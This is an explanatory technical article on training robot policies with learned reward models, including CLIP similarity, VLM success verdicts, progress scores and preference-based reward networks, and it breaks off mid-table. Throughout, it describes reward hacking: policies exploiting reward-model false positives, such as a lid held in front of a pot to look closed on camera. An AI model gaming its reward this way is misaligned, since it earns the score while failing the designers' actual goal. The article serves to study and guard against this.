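# Reward hacking and drift when agents are trained on learned reward models

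## Training an agent on a learned reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to make high rewards more likely. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. Tasks such as working in a kitchen as a robot or operating a computer through screenshots have no built-in reward, so developers increasingly use a reward model, a learned function that scores what the agent did. Many reward models are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text. Their scores contain errors, and training reinforces any behaviour that scores well, even if the score is wrong. This can lead to reward hacking, where the agent raises its score without serving the designers' purpose. It can also lead to reward drift, where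 the meaning of a given score changes during training.

### A lid and a pot

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm the simple task of moving a lid it already holds onto a pot.

The *state* is the whole physical situation at one moment, including where the arm, the lid and the pot are and whether the lid sits on the rim. The arm's controller receives only an *observation* of it, here a camera image and the position of the gripper, and responds with an *action*, a small shift of the gripper. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network, and training changes its parameters. A policy usually assigns probabilities to actions instead of fixing one, so the same starting position can lead to different attempts.

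A *rollout* is one recorded attempt at a task, which lasts 30 steps in the lid task. Each step can carry a reward, and the *return* is the sum of these rewards, often with a discount factor γ that shrinks later ones. Gumbsch and colleagues gave a reward only at the last step, 1 for success and 0 for failure, so without discounting the return equals the final reward. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a success at step 30 gives a return of about 0.75 from step 1.

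Such a sparse reward slows early learning, because a policy that never closes the pot receives only zeros. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore steered the arm through the task by remote control 20 times and mixed these demonstrations into the training data.

### Why the reward is missing

To reward a robot for closing a pot, the training system has to detect whether the pot is closed. Gumbsch and colleagues measured success by checking that the gripper was within 2.5 cm of a target point along each horizontal axis and within 3.5 cm vertically. This works as long as the gripper still holds the lid, but an empty gripper in the right place would also pass. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, allows position tests on the same assumption, that the gripper holds the object rigidly. For most tasks, though, the reward has to come from images, so the robot needs a perception system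 just to tell whether it succeeded.

Engineers can write such a system by hand for one scene. Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023) did so for two tasks in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*. To detect an open drawer, they stuck a red patch on its side and pointed a camera at where the patch would appear. To detect a cloth hanging on a hook, they made the cloth the only red object in view and required the gripper to be wide open, the red pixels to have stopped moving, and the highest red pixel to be above a set height. Both tests suited a controlled laboratory, but they rely on red pixels rather than on recognizing a drawer or a cloth, so a red sleeve in front of the drawer camera could pass for an open drawer.

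Even a careful test mislabels some rollouts. The grasping system *QT-Opt* photographed the bin before and after the arm dropped any object it held, and counted the grasp as a success if the two photographs differed enough. *QT-Opt* (2018) reports that when the developers reviewed 28 grasps marked as failures, they found 3 successes, possibly because small objects changed too few pixels. These errors withheld reward from good behaviour, yet the policy still reached 96 per cent success. The arithmetic below suggests that errors that reward failures are more harmful.

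For some tasks, nobody knows how to write a suitable reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that earns a high reward but isn't what the designer wanted.

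### True and proxy reward, frozen and retrained models

The *true reward* is what the designers want, here a closed pot. The *proxy reward* is the score that training actually uses. Gumbsch and colleagues obtained theirs from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM. It receives five frames of the rollout with a written instruction and outputs a single character, 1 or 0. In symbols, the two rewards are

r = R(s)  and  r̂ = m(o₁, …, o_T, ℓ),

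where s is the state, m the VLM, o₁ to o_T the images and ℓ the instruction. The two functions take different inputs. Whether the lid sits properly is a fact about the state, while the VLM has only pictures, and a picture can leave the decisive detail out.

An experimenter can plot both the learned reward r̂ and the "true" reward, but the policy trains only on r̂. The "true" curve may also be imperfect. For the lid task, it comes from the gripper-position test, which is itself a proxy, though it tracks success much more closely than a verdict on five images does.

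A reward model can be frozen during training or updated as the policy learns. Gumbsch and colleagues froze theirs: they searched for a better wording of the instruction before training began, then kept it fixed, and never changed the VLM's parameters. The same video therefore got the same score throughout training. Christiano and colleagues continually retrained their reward model on people's comparisons of clips of the policy's latest behaviour. They found that this fresh feedback stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

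Retraining the reward model requires people to keep supplying labels. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this style of training, points out that it also makes the reward function non-stationary. A rollout that scored well last week may score badly now. Freezing the model removes that instability, but the scores can still become unreliable because the policy keeps changing and may begin to produce videos unlike any on which people checked the model.

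### From a score to a better policy

Policy-gradient methods, a widely used family of training algorithms, update the policy in a loop. The current policy produces a batch of rollouts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then calculates an *advantage* for each action, which is how much better the outcome was than a baseline expectation. It adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The loop then repeats with the new policy. The score affects the update only through the advantage, and the update uses no other information about how well the agent did the task.

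Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), usually takes its baseline from a second network, the value function, which learns to predict the return. PPO also clips each update, so once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction, such as 20 per cent, in the direction indicated by the advantage, moving it further brings no extra gain. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 20 per cent and −0.39 with no limit on the updates.

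Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the value function. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning in language models, and its baseline is the average score of several attempts at the same task. For a group of G rollouts with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. When the only score comes at the end, every action in the rollout receives the same advantage.

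Suppose the arm makes eight attempts from the same starting position, and two of them score 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The update makes all 30 actions of a successful rollout more probable, including any clumsy detours. Over many groups, the effect on detours should average out, since they also occur in failed rollouts.

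If all eight attempts score 0, there is no difference between them to learn from. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025), a paper on exploration in language models, describes this as a practical limit on hard problems, where most rollouts score 0. If the reward model passes one of the eight failures by mistake, a *false positive*, the mean becomes 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33. The mistaken rollout then gets an advantage of +2.65, more than a real success got in the mixed group. In a group of 64, the number of answers DeepSeekMath sampled per question, a single false positive would get +7.94. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the advantage of any rare score, and real successes are rare early in training.

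These figures are calculated rather than measured, and clipping limits how far any one update can go. But they show why an error rate that looks harmless in a table can change what the policy learns. If the policy can reproduce the cause of a mistake, for example by holding a lid in front of the pot so that it appears on camera to cover the rim, the next batch will contain more of those mistakes.

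The choice of algorithm does not remove the agent's dependence on the learned reward. For the lid task, Gumbsch and colleagues used RLPD, which stores rollouts and learns from them which actions lead to high returns, but those returns also came from the VLM.

### What the KL penalty adds

Many training runs, above all those on language models, charge the policy for moving away from where it started. The objective becomes

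maximize  E[r̂] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E[r̂] is the average proxy reward, π the current policy, π₀ the starting policy or another fixed reference, and β the strength of the charge. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it for one observation, take the actions that π would choose and average log(π(a) / π₀(a)) over them. The result is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π comes to favour actions that π₀ rarely took.

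If the starting policy lowers the lid from above in 90 per cent of attempts and slides it in from the side in the other 10, and training moves it to an even split, the divergence for that decision is about 0.51. With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is about 0.02. This is small compared with a reward of 1, so a policy that gains real or apparent successes by sliding the lid will keep doing so. A larger β would limit the shift.

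The penalty makes sense if the reward model is more reliable near the starting policy, whose behaviour resembles the examples people had when they built or tested the reward model. *DeepSeekMath* presents it as the standard guard against over-optimization, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. However, the formula doesn't include the true reward, so it penalizes a genuine improvement and an exploit equally if they are the same distance from π₀.

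Implementations differ in where they apply the KL penalty and which policy they measure it from. In the usual PPO set-up for language models, developers subtract it from the reward at every token (a word or word fragment, treated as one action). GRPO keeps it separate from the advantage, so the advantage compares only the scores within a group. DeepSeekMath also tested an iterative version. At the start of each round, it resets the reference to the current policy, and it retrains the reward model on the policy's new outputs with 10 per cent of older data mixed in. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves within a round but not over the whole run. Schulman and colleagues tested a different KL term, measured from the policy just before each update, which keeps single steps small but doesn't tie the policy to its starting point.

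### How rewards came to be learned

For most of the history of robot learning, engineers wrote a reward for each task or inferred one from expert demonstrations through inverse reinforcement learning. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents with a reward model learned from people's choices between pairs of clips one or two seconds long. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions. From about 2022 researchers began to use pretrained models as rewards without further training. ZSRM, RoboCLIP, VLM-RM and the system in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) scored how well images matched a description or demonstration of the task. In 2025 and 2026 researchers ​introduced ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine, RoboReward and Robometer, which were trained on robot data that included failures and half-finished attempts. *Robotic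 Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 methods that build on large pretrained models, and new ones continue to appear, including the open success detector *RoboJev* (2026).

How accurate a learned reward model must be depends on how it is used. Liang and colleagues observe that choosing the best of several finished rollouts only requires the model to rank them correctly. In training, however, the policy optimizes against the reward. Anyone who trains an agent this way therefore has to ask where the reward comes from and what evidence supports it. Real tasks usually involve more than one thing worth scoring, so they also have to decide how to combine the scores. Finally, they have to ask what happens to the reward after a policy has spent thousands of rollouts increasing it.

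## Similarity between image and text as a reward

Many of the pretrained rewards of 2022 and 2023 used CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 for matching pictures with captions. The designer writes a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the agent's reward at each step is CLIP's score for how well the current image matches that sentence.

### One space for pictures and sentences

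CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Such a list is an *embedding*, and it works like an arrow in a space of many dimensions. If both arrows have length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is

cos(s, g) = s · g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₖgₖ,

where s is the embedding of the picture and g that of the sentence. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

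In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two encoders together on 400 million pictures with text from the internet. Each training step compared every picture with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, which makes about 1.07 billion combinations. Training raised the cosines of the real pairs and lowered the others. For each picture, the softmax function turned the cosines into probabilities that add up to 1, and training penalized the encoders when the right text got a low probability. Training did the same for each text, using its cosines with all the pictures.

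The softmax depends only on the differences between cosines, so adding 0.2 to all of them would not change its output. Small differences can have a large effect because Radford and colleagues multiplied the cosines by a learned factor of up to 100. At that limit, a cosine 0.05 higher makes the right caption e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as its rival. CLIP can therefore pick out the right caption without giving it a high cosine.

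### A reward for every frame

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine directly as the reward, R(s) = s · g. They first released the work in October 2023. Their training loop for a simulated humanoid runs as follows:

1. Before training, the text encoder embeds the task sentence once.
2. The policy acts in the simulator, and the program stores each step without a reward.
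3. Once 3,200 steps have accumulated, the image encoder embeds their frames in one batch. The program computes the cosines and moves the steps, now with rewards, to a second store.
4. The learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, draws steps from the second store and updates the policy, which then goes on acting.

An episode lasted 100 steps, so one batch covered 32 episodes, and training ran for 10 million steps.

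This set-up rewards the agent at every step for matching the sentence, whereas the lid task gave a reward only at the end. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Rocamonde and colleagues used, a robot that held a pose with a cosine of 0.30 throughout an episode would get a return of about 6.0, compared with about 5.0 for a pose with a cosine of 0.25. The best strategy is therefore to reach the best-matching pose early and stay in it.

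### Goal-baseline regularization

A frame shows more than the robot's pose, and the floor, the lighting and the background all affect its embedding. Rocamonde and colleagues proposed an optional correction, goal-baseline regularization, which needs a second sentence that describes the scene without the task. For the humanoid it was simply "a humanoid robot". If b is the embedding of this baseline, L the line through b and g, and proj_L(s) the point on L nearest to s, the reward becomes

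R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj_L(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖².

The designer chooses α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain cosine, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2 s · g for arrows of length 1. At α = 1 only the position along the line counts. The values in between become clearer if one splits the squared distance with Pythagoras' theorem:

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖proj_L(s) − g‖² − ½ (1 − α)² d²,

where d is the distance from s to the line. So α decides how much a frame loses for content that has nothing to do with the change from baseline to goal.

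In a made-up three-dimensional space, the baseline is b = (1, 0, 0) and the goal is g = (0.8, 0.6, 0). An idle robot in a tidy scene has s = (1, 0, 0), the same as the baseline. A kneeling robot in a cluttered scene has s = (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), where the third coordinate comes from the clutter. The nearest point to the kneeling robot on the line through b and g is (0.84, 0.48, 0), which is close to the goal.

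| Robot | α = 0 (plain cosine) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, tidy scene | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kneeling, cluttered scene | 0.60 | 0.894 | 0.992 |

On the plain cosine, the policy would learn to stand idle. The order reverses at an α of about 0.30.

But the projection can remove useful information along with clutter. If the third coordinate showed whether the knees touched the floor, a robot hovering above the floor at (0.48, 0.36, −0.8) would also score 0.992. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledged that the line may leave out something relevant, so they treated α as a setting to tune.

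The evidence for the method comes more from measurements of the reward than from better policies. In MountainCar, a standard task in which a car has to get up a hill, regularization gave the reward a smoother slope towards the summit, provided the scene had realistic textures. For kneeling, it brought the scores closer to human labels, especially with small CLIP models. On the three humanoid tasks where plain cosine similarity fell short, an α of 0.2 made little difference, and larger values made the results worse.

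### Eight poses for a humanoid

The main experiment used the plain cosine similarity. Rocamonde and colleagues wrote one sentence for each of eight poses and kept the first wording they tried. They trained four times per pose from different random starting points, picked the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward, and recorded 100 rollouts of it. One author then judged how much of each rollout the robot had spent in the right pose, and at least half counted as a success.

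Five poses reached 100 per cent: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. "Hands on hips" reached 64 per cent, and standing on one leg and crossing the arms both got 0. More work on the wording and settings brought no major improvement. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the humanoid's round feet make standing on one leg very hard or impossible. They also think CLIP could not distinguish hands on hips or crossed arms from ordinary standing, which both poses closely resemble.

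These figures describe the best of four runs rather than a typical one. The only check independent of CLIP was made by a single judge, who had a stake in the result and knew which pose to look for. Rocamonde and colleagues called the procedure very basic and possibly biased, and published videos so that others could judge. A lenient judge could hardly turn 0 into 100 per cent, but the 64 per cent figure is less reliable.

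They also trained the kneeling task with four CLIP models of different sizes, two runs each. Only the largest, ViT-bigG-14, worked, with 100 per cent success, while the other three got 0. Yet the reward itself had improved gradually with size. To measure this, they had an author label frames as kneeling or not, and calculated the EPIC distance between CLIP's scores and the labels. In this setting the distance is

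D = √(1 − ρ) / √2,

where ρ is the correlation between the two. It fell steadily from the smallest model to the largest, so a modest gain in the reward separated complete failure from complete success. A designer who had only the distances could not have told in advance where that jump would come. In a summary of the same work, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *VLM-RM*, add that smaller models produced some behaviour that looked like reward hacking, which disappeared with bigger ones.

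### Pictures unlike photographs

The simulation's appearance mattered almost as much as the model. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot knelt successfully in 36 per cent of rollouts. More realistic colours on the robot and background raised this to 91 per cent, and a fixed camera with a better view of the robot brought it to 100 per cent. The task and the robot's body stayed the same throughout.

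MountainCar gave the same result. With its usual line drawing of a hill, Rocamonde and colleagues could not train a successful agent, but with textures on the hill and car they reached 100 per cent success at most values of α. CLIP learned from internet pictures, and they think a bare drawing is too unlike those for the cosine similarity to mean much. A designer can repaint a simulator to suit CLIP, but can't do the same to a real workshop or hospital corridor.

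### No absolute zero

The cosine can in theory run from −1 to 1, but *CLIPScore* (2021), a method for grading captions, reports observing no negative values, and *Faster Diffusion* (2023) gives the usual range as roughly 0 to 0.4. *ReCAST* (2026) attributes the narrow range to CLIP's image and text embeddings lying in separate cones of the space. Right and wrong captions can score very close together. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which compared real captions with altered ones for 22,000 pairs, the median cosine was 0.303 for the real captions and 0.294 for the altered ones. Part of this closeness arises because CLIP reads only 77 tokens, and in 43 per cent of the pairs the alteration came later in the text.

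The training system therefore can't determine from a cosine of 0.29 whether a pot is closed. Rewards that are always positive also cause trouble when episodes can end early. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the episode usually ends when the pole falls, so any positive reward teaches the agent to keep the pole up, because longer episodes accumulate more reward. Rocamonde and colleagues removed the early ending so that success would be evidence about CLIP. In a task that ends on completion, the same effect would discourage the agent from finishing, since finishing would cut off further reward.

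One remedy is to compare the goal with other goals. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* applies a softmax to the cosines of several task descriptions,

p(goal) = exp(cos(s, g) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(s, g′) / τ),

where the sum runs over all the descriptions g′ and the temperature τ sets how sharply small differences count. The agent gets 1 if p exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the goal has a cosine of 0.28, two alternatives have 0.26 and 0.25, and τ is 0.01. The goal's probability is then 0.84, which passes a threshold of 0.5, and adding the same amount to all three cosines would leave it unchanged. But the probabilities must always add up to 1, so a frame in which the agent has achieved none of the listed goals can still give one of them a large share. The reward now depends on which alternatives the designer lists.

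The wording of the task description also matters. For agents that opened apps on an Android device, descriptions such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better than "Open [TASK]", perhaps because captions usually describe a picture rather than give a command.

### Where things are in the picture

CLIP is poor at distinguishing poses such as crossed arms and hands on hips, which involve the same body parts in different places. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that the geometry of CLIP's embedding space causes this problem and that better training would not remove it. For example, the embedding of a picture of a red car and a black ball should be close to those of a car and a ball and far from those of other objects. The best place for it is then the sum of the car and ball embeddings, scaled to length 1. Each colour shifts its object's embedding slightly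 towards the embedding of the word for that colour, so the sum becomes car plus ball plus red plus black, the same as for a black car and a red ball. Kang and colleagues give a related proof for spatial relations.

The proof concerns an idealized space with a limited set of objects, so it doesn't settle how often a real model fails. Test results are more direct evidence of that. On WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations on which guessing gives 25 per cent, a CLIP model scored 31.9 per cent. That model was much smaller than the one used to train the humanoid to kneel. The humanoid results suggest that size helps with whole-body poses, but it did not help enough with the position of the hands.

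### Motion and whole videos

A single frame also contains no movement. For "a humanoid robot running", the reward is highest in the pose that looks most like running, and the agent gains nothing by leaving that pose. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, tested this by adding image similarity to the ordinary task reward of a simulated humanoid. The average return in the running task fell from 647.87 to 14.93 out of a possible 1,000. It rose from 576.59 to 728.69 for standing but fell in both sitting tasks. They used ViT-H-14, one of the models that Rocamonde and colleagues had tried and failed to use to teach kneeling, and a second network that approximated its scores. The test therefore doesn't show image similarity at its best, but a larger CLIP model would still score one frame at a time.

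*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rewarded an agent according to how well a video of its whole rollout matched a sentence or a single demonstration video. S3D, an encoder trained on clips of people doing everyday activities, embedded 32 frames from each rollout. The agent received one reward at the end, the product z_d · z_v, where z_v is the embedding of the rollout and z_d is the embedding of the sentence or demonstration. In tests on simulated robot arms, policies trained this way did two to three times as well as policies from competing methods that also used a single demonstration. When Sontakke and colleagues replaced S3D with CLIP and scored only the last frame, they got no useful signal.

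A reward for resembling a demonstration video also rewards copying the video's irrelevant details. In one video, the robot twirled its wrist as it opened a hinged cabinet. The trained policy copied the twirl, missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge. The imitation happened to accomplish the task, but the reward did not depend on whether the door opened. Sontakke and colleagues also used the true task reward to choose which version of each policy to keep, and a real robot would not have that reward.

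### After plain similarity

Since these early results, researchers have largely moved to VLMs that answer a question, as in the lid task, and to trained reward models such as *RoboReward* (2026). They now use plain similarity mainly as a baseline and as an easily computed supplement to another reward.

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, use the similarity between image and text as a supplementary reward. Their score is 0.7 times the frame's similarity to the goal sentence minus 0.3 times its similarity to the first frame of the episode, so the agent also gains by changing the scene. CLIP takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, while a VLM that first writes a caption takes about 2 seconds. On 18 pairs of frames in which the task had moved forward, the CLIP score rose in 13 and the best captioning system's score rose in 12, a difference too small to rank them. Both had trouble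 with fine work, such as inserting a peg that takes up about 7 pixels in CLIP's input. CLIP divides its input into patches 32 pixels wide, so the whole peg fits inside one patch and the score barely changes as the peg goes in.

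## Verdicts, progress scores and preferences as rewards

A VLM that generates text can answer questions, whereas CLIP only scores how well a picture fits a sentence. The designer can ask the VLM whether the robot finished the task, how much of it is done, or which of two attempts went better. The question determines what the reward means and where the VLM fits into training.

### A verdict at the end of the episode

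Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, rewarded robot policies with a yes-or-no verdict from a frozen VLM, Qwen3-VL. The policies were vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and an instruction and output robot actions. They practised inside a world model, a video generator that predicts what the camera would show after each action. Training repeated these steps:

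1. The policy acts in the world model, and the program samples the resulting video at four frames per second.
2. Qwen3-VL receives the frames and the task description. The prompt asks for a brief analysis and then one word, "Success" or "Failure".
3. The VLM answers five times, with some randomness. The rollout gets a reward of 1 if at least four answers are "Success", and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO compares the rewards of eight rollouts and updates the policy.

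Longer prompts with criteria specific to robots worked worse, because they made the VLM too strict and it missed real successes.

The vote filters out most false successes when the VLM's answers vary, but not when it gives the same wrong answer nearly every time. Suppose the VLM answers "Success" half the time for a certain failed rollout. If the five answers are independent, the rollout passes with a probability of 0.19. If the VLM gives the wrong answer nine times out of ten, the probability is 0.92. Wang and colleagues therefore added a check on the video. For every apparent success, the world model generated a second video from the same actions but with different random noise, and the rollout did not count as a success if the VLM judged the new video a failure. This catches successes the world model invented, but it cannot catch an error the VLM makes on both videos.

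On a real robot arm, average success over four tasks rose from 50.0 to 71.7 per cent, with 30 trials per task. In simulation, Wang and colleagues also tried a small success classifier trained on one expert demonstration per task. The policies started with a success rate of 43.4 per cent. Without the second-video check, this rose to 49.4 per cent with the VLM's verdicts but fell to 31.7 per cent with the classifier's, because the classifier had seen only a few expert recordings and misjudged the policies' untidy videos.

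A verdict gives a near miss the same reward as no attempt. In three simulated tasks, *RoboReward* compared learned verdicts with two learned progress scores, one continuous and one with five levels. Policies trained on either progress score did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's own success signal, while policies trained on the learned verdict did clearly worse.

### A completion percentage for every frame

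*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) found that a VLM doesn't give reliable progress scores when it is simply shown a video and asked for a percentage at each frame. If the frames are in order, the VLM tends to output steadily rising numbers whatever the robot does. One possible reason is that VLMs train on ordered video, so the order itself becomes a cue.

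Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), takes 30 frames from the video, keeps the first in place as a reference, and shuffles the rest. The VLM then outputs a whole number from 0 to 100 for each frame, with its earlier answers in its input, and GVL puts the numbers back in time order. A frame's place in the list no longer reveals when it occurred, so the VLM has to rely on what the frame shows. The first frame stays fixed because many videos also make sense backwards. Without it, shuffled frames of a robot opening a drawer could equally come from a robot closing one.

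Ma and colleagues scored the predictions with value-order correlation, the rank correlation between the predicted percentages and the true order of the frames, which runs from −1 to 1. Estimates of 0, 20, 60, 40 and 100 for five successive frames give 0.9. If the robot drops the object at the end and the estimates are 0, 30, 60, 90 and 10, the correlation is 0.4. On one large set of robot demonstrations, GVL averaged 0.74. Asking about each frame separately gave −0.08, because the answers were inconsistent with each other.

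The same correlation can be used to detect success. Ma and colleagues counted a rollout as a failure if its correlation was below 0.5, so the dropped-object example above would count as a failure. On six simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, this method was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for asking a VLM directly whether the robot succeeded. Without shuffling, successful and failed rollouts got almost the same correlations.

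However, a high correlation on successful demonstrations shows only that the scores rise with time. A model that ignored the video and simply output the elapsed time would get a perfect 1, as Liang and colleagues confirm in their survey of robotic reward models. The measure also suits tasks with a single natural order, so it is of little use for stirring or wiping.

GVL's percentages did not reward a policy during trial and error in these experiments. Ma and colleagues used them to train policies on recorded demonstrations, giving each recorded action the weight

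exp(τ · (vₖ₊₁ − vₖ)),

where vₖ and vₖ₊₁ are the progress estimates before and after the action and τ sets how strongly the difference counts. The policy therefore learned most from actions that seemed to advance the task. On seven real tasks with ten trials each, the weighting improved success on four, left one unchanged and made two worse. In those two, opening a drawer and removing gears, the overhead camera lacked the resolution to show progress, and the value-order correlations were only 0.09 and 0.19.

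### Comparisons and a fitted reward network

Judging which of two images is closer to a goal may be easier than scoring each one. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) describes a training loop built on such comparisons. As the policy acts, its camera images are stored. At set intervals, the program draws pairs of these images and asks a VLM to describe how well each one achieves the goal. A second prompt turns that description into a label indicating which image is better. The program then trains a separate reward network on all the labels so far, and uses its outputs as rewards to train the policy.

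To turn choices into scores, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the network's scores for two images, the predicted probability that A is better is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Training minimizes −log P, where P is the probability of the VLM's choice, computed from the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that A is better is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the VLM chose A and 1.31 if it chose B. When the VLM chose B, the update lowers A's score relative to B's.

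Only the difference between the scores matters, as with CLIP's softmax, so no particular score means that the pot is closed. Liang and colleagues conclude in their survey that such scores are meaningful only for ranking items similar to those in the training comparisons.

The VLM stays frozen in this loop, but new labels keep changing the reward network. *Motif* (2023) took a similar approach with text, using a language model to compare captions of events in the computer game NetHack.

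The network also saves time. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, did without it and used the VLM's comparison of two frames as a reward of +1 or −1. Each comparison took about 7 seconds because the VLM first wrote a short explanation, while a progress score took 0.36 seconds and a verdict 0.34. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps a learned reward function but replaces the comparisons with ratings of single observations, and reports that this makes better use of the VLM's answers.

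### Reward code

In *Eureka* (2024), a large language model writes the reward function for each task as a program. For the lid task, the program might subtract the distance between the lid and the rim at every step. Such a program runs quickly and an engineer can read it, but it needs the exact positions of the objects. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROBOMETER* that most systems of this kind rely on such information, which a simulator has and a real robot often lacks.

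### RoboReward: grades from 1 to 5

General-purpose VLMs have not learned to grade robots. The large collections of robot recordings contain mostly successes, so a reward model trained on them alone would see few failures. RoboReward therefore creates failure examples from successful recordings in two ways.

The first method was to keep the video and change the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and no success for "clean the pot on the stove". One language model analysed the video and planned instructions that should earn grades 1 to 4, and another wrote them out. The team also cut videos of complete successes short, so that they showed attempts that stopped early. A VLM, GPT-5 mini, checked the results and rejected examples whose grade did not fit the video. The team then added rollouts, including natural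 failures, from RoboArena, a project in which people grade robot policies.

A grade of 1 means no relevant change, 4 means that one minor requirement is missing, and 5 means that the robot met every requirement. The team trained two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 45,072 graded examples. It then tested 22 models on 2,831 further examples that people had checked. The score was the average distance from the correct grade:

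| Model | All test data | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

These were leading VLMs in late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The overall figures may make GPT-5 mini look better than it is, because the team had already discarded examples where that model disagreed with the grade. The RoboArena column is more informative because its grades came from people watching real policies.

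Training the 4B model without the manufactured failures raised its overall error from 0.845 to 1.450 but barely changed its error on RoboArena, which went from 0.806 to 0.797. The team reads this as evidence that manufactured failures help the model generalize across robots and scenes. Another explanation is that much of the test consists of failures made in the same way, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

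Some errors were basic. Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that missed a drawer's handle and left the drawer closed, but 2 to a robot that opened it. When the task was to put a toy monkey on a towel, the model gave 5 to a video that ended with the monkey apparently still hanging from the gripper. Asked to describe the videos, it named the objects correctly. But for the closed drawer it described the usual steps of such a task, with fingers closing around the handle and a successful pull, neither of which the video clearly showed.

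### Robometer: progress, success and preference

RoboReward needs a grade for every training video. Labelling is expensive, and the right grade at each moment of a failed attempt is often unclear. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained Robometer, a reward model that can learn from ungraded failures by comparing them with better attempts. Its training data contain more than a million trajectories, or recorded attempts, by people and 21 kinds of robot.

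Robometer adds three outputs to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. At each frame it estimates progress and the probability of success, and when it receives two videos, it also predicts which one did the task better. Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference.

For a successful demonstration of T frames, the progress target at frame t is t/T, and the success target is 1 only at the last frame. An ungraded failure has no progress target and is used in the preference loss as the worse video in a pair. Other pairs combine a video of the requested task with one of a different task, which gets a progress target of 0. In a third kind of pair, part of a successful video runs backwards, and the progress targets fall during that part.

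Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained versions without the comparisons to see what the comparisons added, and tested each version on unfamiliar robots and scenes. They measured ranking with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. τ was 0.31 with progress targets alone, 0.54 with preferences, and 0.64 with preferences and failed attempts. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.64 means 82 per cent of pairs were in the right order. The correlation between score and time in successful videos hardly changed, at 0.93, 0.95 and 0.94, so a developer who checked only that correlation would have missed almost all of the improvement in ranking.

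### Policies trained on the two models

Several teams have trained policies with these reward models. The table gives success rates in per cent. The first two rows come from the RoboReward team, the next two from Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, and the last from Wu and colleagues.

| Task | Before | RoboReward | Robometer | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy monkey onto towel | 5 | 50 | not tested | Human 75, Gemini Robotics-ER 10 |
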